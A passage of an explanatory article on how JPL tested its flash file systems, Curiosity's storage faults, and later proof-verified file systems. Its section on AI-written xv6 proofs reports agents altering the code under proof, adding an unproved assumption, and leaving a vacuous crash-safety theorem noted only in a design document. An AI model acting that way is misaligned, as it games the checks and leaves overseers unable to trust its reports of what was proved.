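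For NVDS, the researchers first had Splat generate the entire contents of a tiny flash device with 3 blocks of 3 56-byte pages, or 504 bytes in total. The test mounted the device and then wrote to it. In 13 days Splat generated 79,548 devices, but NVDS could not mount any of them, so the test never reached the write. This happened because there are far more possible invalid devices than valid ones.

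The researchers then started from a freshly formatted device and let Splat choose only the parameters of three writes and a read, 32 bytes in all. Splat quickly found an arithmetic overflow. Before accessing a file, NVDS added two numbers and checked that the result lay within the file. In 32-bit arithmetic, a very large sum wraps round to a small one, so 4,294,967,290 plus 16 gives 10. That result would pass the check for a 100-byte file even though the access was far out of bounds.

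Random testing and model checking had missed this error because LaRS had restricted both to sizes that seemed reasonable. Including one very large size would not have been enough, since the sum had to wrap round to a value smaller than the file's size. Allowing all 32-bit values would have made useful random operations very rare and given SPIN far too many values to explore. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they found the same error in other systems. It was the only error Splat found that the other methods had missed, but it allowed a program to overrun a memory buffer, so finding it easily justified the effort.

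### Faults in the tester

The test program was complicated and changed often. Over four months, after the program had already found important errors, LaRS discovered several faults in it that were introduced during improvements and changes to the file system's interface. The group noticed them only because independent testing had exposed very basic file system errors that the test program should have caught. Otherwise the tests would have kept passing and given false confidence.

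Groce and colleagues propose tracking path coverage, which slows model checking by 12 to 15%. In ten minutes, the standard version of the tester explored 11,615 paths through the code that removes directories. A version with a fault in its handling of path names explored only one. Such a drop is obvious after a short run, even when a simple count of branches may look normal.

Smaller changes in coverage are harder to interpret. The published path counts for eight file operations add up to only 5% less for a faulty version of the tester that never simulated resets than for the standard version. Adding rename to the tests reduced the total by 23%, because the tester then had to cover more kinds of operation in the same ten minutes. A fall in coverage is therefore a reason to inspect the tester, and even a small fall can result from a serious fault. Groce and colleagues also suggest planting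 simple errors in the file system to check that the tester finds them.

### Curiosity's flash problems

LaRS prepared versions of NVFS, NVDS and RAMFS for Curiosity's flight software. In February 2013, the rover's main computer developed the flash errors that forced controllers to switch to the backup. According to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, a single memory chip was failing during erasures, probably because of a bad connection or a defective part. The chip had been erased only about 50 times and was expected to last for 100,000 erasures.

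The same account says that errors in the flight software made the hardware fault worse. Several tasks hung and kept the computer from turning off. Timers that should have forced a reboot kept being reset, and the rover could have lost power within three to six days. Engineers isolated the bad memory and restarted the computer with a flash file system half the original size.

Other problems followed. In March 2013, a software bug attached an unrelated file to a command file and sent the rover into safe mode, according to JPL's *New Curiosity Safe Mode Status Expected to be Brief*. *Six Years and 184 Tickets* (Holloway, Denison and colleagues) mentions a 2016 file system anomaly that the team corrected with a software update in June 2020. *Building a lifeboat* (Byrne, Quade and colleagues, 2022) reports that a storage chip in one of the rover's two computers failed in 2019. Engineers moved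 that computer's file systems to another chip with 1.5% of the capacity, as *R-Hope* (Peper, Byrne and Holloway, 2021) explains.

None of these accounts mentions NVFS. The 2013 software errors and the 2016 anomaly could have involved it or other code that used the flash. They are not evidence that LaRS's testing failed, but they do show that Curiosity's file storage had problems.

### Later work at Stony Brook

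Holzmann later worked with researchers at Stony Brook University on the problem that had made LaRS give up Linux. *Model-Checking Support for File System Development* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes MCFS, a SPIN-based tool that compares Linux file systems. At first, MCFS saved and restored only the disk's contents. The kernel still had its own copies of some data in memory, such as a directory that did not yet exist on the restored disk, and this mismatch corrupted the file systems. Making the kernel write its data to disk did not help, because the kernel still did not reread the disk after it was restored.

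Unmounting and remounting the file system around every operation worked, but it slowed the search and hid any error that depended on data remaining in memory. Saving a whole virtual machine preserved that data but limited the tool to 20 or 30 operations a second.

The researchers concluded that file systems should provide their own save and restore commands, and wrote one that does, VeriFS. Comparing two versions of VeriFS was 5.8 times as fast as comparing the Linux file systems ext2 and ext4. MCFS found four bugs in VeriFS during its development. In one, which appeared only after more than 1.2 million operations, VeriFS sometimes failed to record a file's new length after adding data to it. Another occurred when VeriFS restored an earlier state, because the kernel still had a record of a directory that the restore had removed.

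Metis, the newer tool described earlier, takes the same approach. Liu and colleagues added save and restore commands to its reference system, RefFS, which Metis explores 3 to 28 times as fast as it explores established Linux file systems. For the month-long comparison with ext4, they ran 18 copies of Metis at once, using 557 days of computing time. Metis's summary of a file system includes file contents, unlike the hash in JPL's random tests. Developers have confirmed five of the 12 potential bugs it found in other file systems. Metis still has to remount those systems between operations, so it can miss errors that depend on what the kernel keeps in memory.

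## The challenge to build a provably correct file system

Random testing and model checking left most of NVFS's possible states unexplored. A mathematical proof can cover all of them. In 2005, while LaRS was building its first flash file system, Joshi and Holzmann challenged other researchers to produce a file system with such a proof.

In 2003 the computer scientist Tony Hoare called for a verifying compiler, which would use automated reasoning to check that the programs it compiles are correct. His challenge was meant to take 15 years. In *A mini challenge*, Joshi and Holzmann (2007) proposed building a provably correct file system as a smaller first project that would take two to three years. They hoped it would also give researchers the standard notations, common formats and benchmark libraries they would need to work together on Hoare's goal.

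### What researchers had to build

Others had suggested starting with the Linux kernel. *Verified File-System v1.0*, a report from the University of Minho in Portugal, explains that the kernel was far too large to verify in a couple of years, whereas most file systems had a well-defined interface in POSIX. GC6's *The FLASH filestore Mini-Challenge*, a 2007 summary by researchers who helped organise the work, adds that the data structures and algorithms were well understood, but reliability requirements still made the problem hard enough to be interesting.

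GC6 lists 20 operations for a first version. They include creating, reading, writing, truncating and renaming files, making and listing directories, and formatting and mounting the device. Researchers could leave out file permissions, links, pipes and sockets.

The file system also had to guarantee that each operation is atomic even if the power fails, and that operations running at the same time produce the same result as if they had run one after another in some order. GC6 notes that the power-loss guarantee slows the file system down and may be too strict for embedded systems in general.

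### JPL's own plan

LaRS began work on its own challenge in mid-2005. It built simulators of the flash hardware, the most accurate of which reproduced a memory card bit by bit. It also started writing the POSIX requirements as formal statements, and used SPIN and the theorem prover ACL2 to check parts of the design.

Holzmann and colleagues describe the planned verification as a sandwich, with the file system between a SPIN model of its user, which generates the operations, and a SPIN model of the hardware, which generates the failures.

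Their simplified hardware model handles three commands:

- **Read:** reading a written page can fail, unless the file system used a verified write to store it.
- **Write:** the page must be free. The write either succeeds or turns the block bad.
- **Erase:** erasing a bad block always fails. Erasing a good one either frees all its pages or turns it bad.

The user is harder to model, because even a tiny file system allows an enormous number of directory trees, names and file contents. LaRS therefore planned a series of limited user models, each to check a few requirements. In one, the user reads and writes a single file and sometimes goes back to its start, while the hardware fails at arbitrary moments. SPIN searched this case exhaustively on the prototype's real code, using simple abstractions, but no comparable search ever finished for the whole file system.

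The group also wrote the code to make it easier to verify. It banned recursion and used two data structures to hold all the state that SPIN had to track. A script turned the program's call graph, which shows which functions call which, into a SPIN model. LaRS used this model to check that the code took locks in a consistent order and stayed within its stack memory.

### A formula stronger than its description

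Holzmann and colleagues give a sample requirement: no page is written more than once before it is erased. They express it in linear temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another:

[] (pw -> X (!pw U be))

Here pw means that a given page is written, and be means that the block containing it is erased. [] means "at every moment", X means "from the next step", ! means "not" and U means "until". So after each write to the page, it must not be written again until its block is erased.

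But SPIN's U is the strong form of "until", so p U q holds only if q eventually happens. SPIN's definition of <>q ("eventually q") as true U q depends on this. The sample formula therefore also requires every block that receives a write to be erased later, which the English sentence does not.

A correct file system could break this stronger rule. If it writes a page once and the block then goes bad, no later erase of that block can succeed in the hardware model, so *be* never happens. The formula is then false even though nothing wrote the page twice. It would also be false if the user stopped using the device.

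Holzmann and colleagues probably did not intend this, because they give eventual erasure as a separate requirement:

[] (ob -> <> be)

Here ob means that a block contains only obsolete pages. If the device starts empty, the first formula already implies this one, since every obsolete page must have been written at some point. Adding the case in which no further write ever happens makes the first formula match its description:

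[] (pw -> X ((!pw U be) || [] !pw))

The original version would cause false alarms but would not hide a double write. The hardware model also checks the rule more directly, by asserting that a page is free whenever the file system writes to it.

### How far JPL got

Ideally, LaRS would have proved the design correct and then proved that the C code followed it. It spent about three months on the first step with ACL2, which can prove theorems about complex data structures but needs a person to supply many of the intermediate steps. In a later overview, Groce and colleagues report that this work produced over 230 theorems in about 3,200 lines. Together, these theorems showed that one function, which creates a directory, is partially correct, meaning that it gives the right result if it finishes.

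The researchers had to generalise many of the theorems before ACL2 could prove them, and finding the right generalisation was often difficult. Proving that no directory could end up inside itself was also hard. The design was not divided into layers that suited a proof, so they had to add variables to help ACL2 show that functions would terminate. They later reorganised the design to make such proofs easier.

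The group had more success with the 50-line path-name function that SPIN had checked. In two seconds, the constraint-solving tool Splat covered all 137 execution paths through it for names of up to six characters, which was CBMC's limit. For 12 characters, it covered 36,857 paths in a little over an hour. Covering every path is a weaker check than CBMC's, which covers every input, because two inputs can follow the same path yet only one may give a wrong result. Groce and colleagues thought this unlikely for such a simple function.

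They say they stopped short of a full proof because they had limited time and staff, and because the requirements and hardware behaviour kept changing. Even if they had finished a proof of the design, they would still have had to connect it to the flight code. They concluded that complete verification would take more effort than they could manage, and concentrated on finding errors.

### Early models from other groups

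Progress elsewhere was also slow. By December 2007, according to GC6, researchers had put half of an older specification of the Unix file system into a form that a proof tool could check. They had also proved a link between the specification and a data structure like Java's HashMap.

In 2008 Eunsuk Kang and Daniel Jackson at MIT modelled a complete flash file system design in Alloy, a language whose tool checks every case up to a chosen size. Their model included wear-levelling, block reclamation and recovery from power loss. They compared it with a much simpler model in which a file is an array of data. A year later, Paul Taverne and Kees Pronk at Delft wrote a small flash file system in PROMELA and used SPIN to check its recovery from power loss exhaustively within fixed limits.

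Both projects dealt with the power failures that make flash file systems difficult, but neither produced code that a spacecraft could run. Their results also applied only up to the sizes they checked. Researchers still use the approach. *Verification of Flash File System Crash Consistency Based on Model Checking* (Yuan, 2026) uses it to check whether flash file systems keep their data intact after a crash.

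### Verified file systems that run

Researchers at the University of Augsburg in Germany built Flashix in direct response to the challenge. They started with a specification of the POSIX operations and replaced it, step by step, with more detailed models, ending at the commands of a flash driver. At each step they used the interactive theorem prover KIV to prove that the new model did nothing that the previous one ruled out. The proofs cover wear-levelling and recovery from power loss.

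A program then translates the most detailed models into C code that runs on Linux. The proofs assume that this translator, the C compiler and the model of the flash hardware are correct. Flashix keeps some recent changes in memory, so a power failure can undo completed operations. The group published its first model in 2009 and was still extending the proofs to concurrent operations in 2021.

BilbyFs, another flash file system, came from NICTA, the Australian laboratory that had earlier proved the seL4 operating system kernel correct. Its developers wrote it in a new language, Cogent, whose compiler produces both C code and a proof that the C code matches the Cogent program. The proof removes the need to trust a translator like the one in Flashix.

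The developers proved only two BilbyFs operations correct: sync, which writes buffered changes to flash, and iget, which looks up a file's record. These proofs took 9.25 person-months and about 13,000 lines of proof for 1,350 lines of Cogent code. They also rely on some unverified C code and on the Linux layer that manages flash blocks.

FSCQ, which MIT researchers published in 2015, has a more complete proof but stores its data on an ordinary disk. Proofs about programs usually state what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards. The FSCQ team added a third condition, which describes every state the disk might be in if the computer crashes while the code is running. They then proved that recovery works from all of these states, so each operation is atomic even if the computer crashes.

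FSCQ handles one operation at a time. It runs as an ordinary Linux program, and its proof relies on the proof checker Coq, the Haskell compiler and Linux's interface for such programs. The specifications and proofs took much more work than the code, but a few researchers could do it. Later, AtomFS was proved correct for concurrent operations but not for crashes, and DaisyNFS, a file server, was proved correct for both. Like FSCQ, they did not deal with raw flash.

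### Proofs written by AI agents

The newest result also comes from MIT. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), two of FSCQ's developers, prove the correctness of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. About 30% of the xv6 kernel is a file system. AI agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the proofs, and Rocq (formerly Coq) checked them.

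The proof applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. It covers several processors working at once, the disk driver and power failures at any moment. Its main assumptions are that Rocq works and that the models of the processor, memory and devices are accurate.

To survive a power failure, xv6 first writes all changed blocks to a log on the disk, then writes a header that lists them, and finally copies them to their proper places. If power fails before xv6 writes the header, the changes have no effect. If it fails afterwards, xv6 finishes the copying when it restarts.

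The proof tracks two versions of the disk's contents. D is what the disk would contain after recovery, and M is the current version in memory, including changes not yet committed. Writing the header is the only step that changes D, which then becomes equal to M. Since xv6 waits for all operations in progress to finish before this step, M is consistent when it becomes permanent. A block consists of two disk sectors, but the disk guarantees only that each sector is written completely or not at all. The proof therefore relies on the header occupying the first 124 bytes of its block, which lie within one sector.

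The work uncovered ten errors in the xv6 kernel, four of them in the file system. In one, when a write failed partway through copying its data, xv6 did not log the partly changed block. Programs then read the new data until the block was dropped from memory, and the old data after that.

The project took two researchers 102 days, or at most about seven person-months, for 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. BilbyFs needed more effort than that for two operations. The difference is still large even though the two projects proved different things and Kaashoek and Zeldovich already had long experience of verifying file systems. The project cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus computer rental. When the researchers updated xv6, the agents typically repaired the proofs in 35 minutes.

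The agents were much better at writing proofs than at deciding what to prove. The researchers had to design most of the abstractions and the rules for sharing data between processors. An error elsewhere in xv6 made one function impossible to prove correct, so an agent changed the xv6 code to get round the problem. The researchers caught this change, as well as an unproved assumption that an agent added in another attempt.

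A more serious problem lasted until near the end of the project. The crash-safety theorem assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it showed nothing about recovery. Rocq could not detect this, because the theorem was true as stated. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished. They then corrected the theorem.

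AI-written proofs are spreading beyond file systems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

Recent work on flash has focused on the firmware inside solid-state drives, which makes flash look like an ordinary disk. *CertiFlash* (Gupta, Kabra et al., 2026) proves that a general model of this firmware returns the right data and keeps different users' data apart, even while it reclaims blocks and levels wear. Earlier proofs, including the one for Flashix, each applied to a single design. Designers can reuse most of the CertiFlash proof, and four test cases needed between 27 and 3,231 additional lines. But the proofs concern models of the firmware, and the six operations they cover do not include recovery from power loss.

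### How much of the challenge has been met

Nobody met the original deadline of two or three years. It took about ten years to produce a running file system with a proof covering crashes. The hoped-for standard notations did not emerge either. The main projects used different languages, proof tools and definitions of correctness, so their results are hard to compare, even though comparison was one of GC6's aims.

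Researchers can now prove that a practical file system is correct, including when power fails and operations run at the same time. They can also automate much of the proof writing, as xv6 shows, although people still have to choose and check the theorems.

No system described here meets all the requirements. Flashix comes closest because it was built for flash and covers the widest range of the required behaviour, but it can lose completed operations and depends on an unverified translator. The xv6 proof has the strongest link to running code, but xv6 uses a disk and lacks rename, the operation that caused many of the subtle errors at JPL. Other programs can also change directories while xv6 follows a path to open a file, so opening a file is not a single step and does not meet the 2005 guarantee that concurrent operations behave as if they had run one after another.

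Holzmann and colleagues at JPL also wanted protection against the page-address errors that radiation can cause. The proofs for Flashix, BilbyFs, FSCQ and xv6 all assume that the storage device uses the address it receives, so they do not cover these errors.
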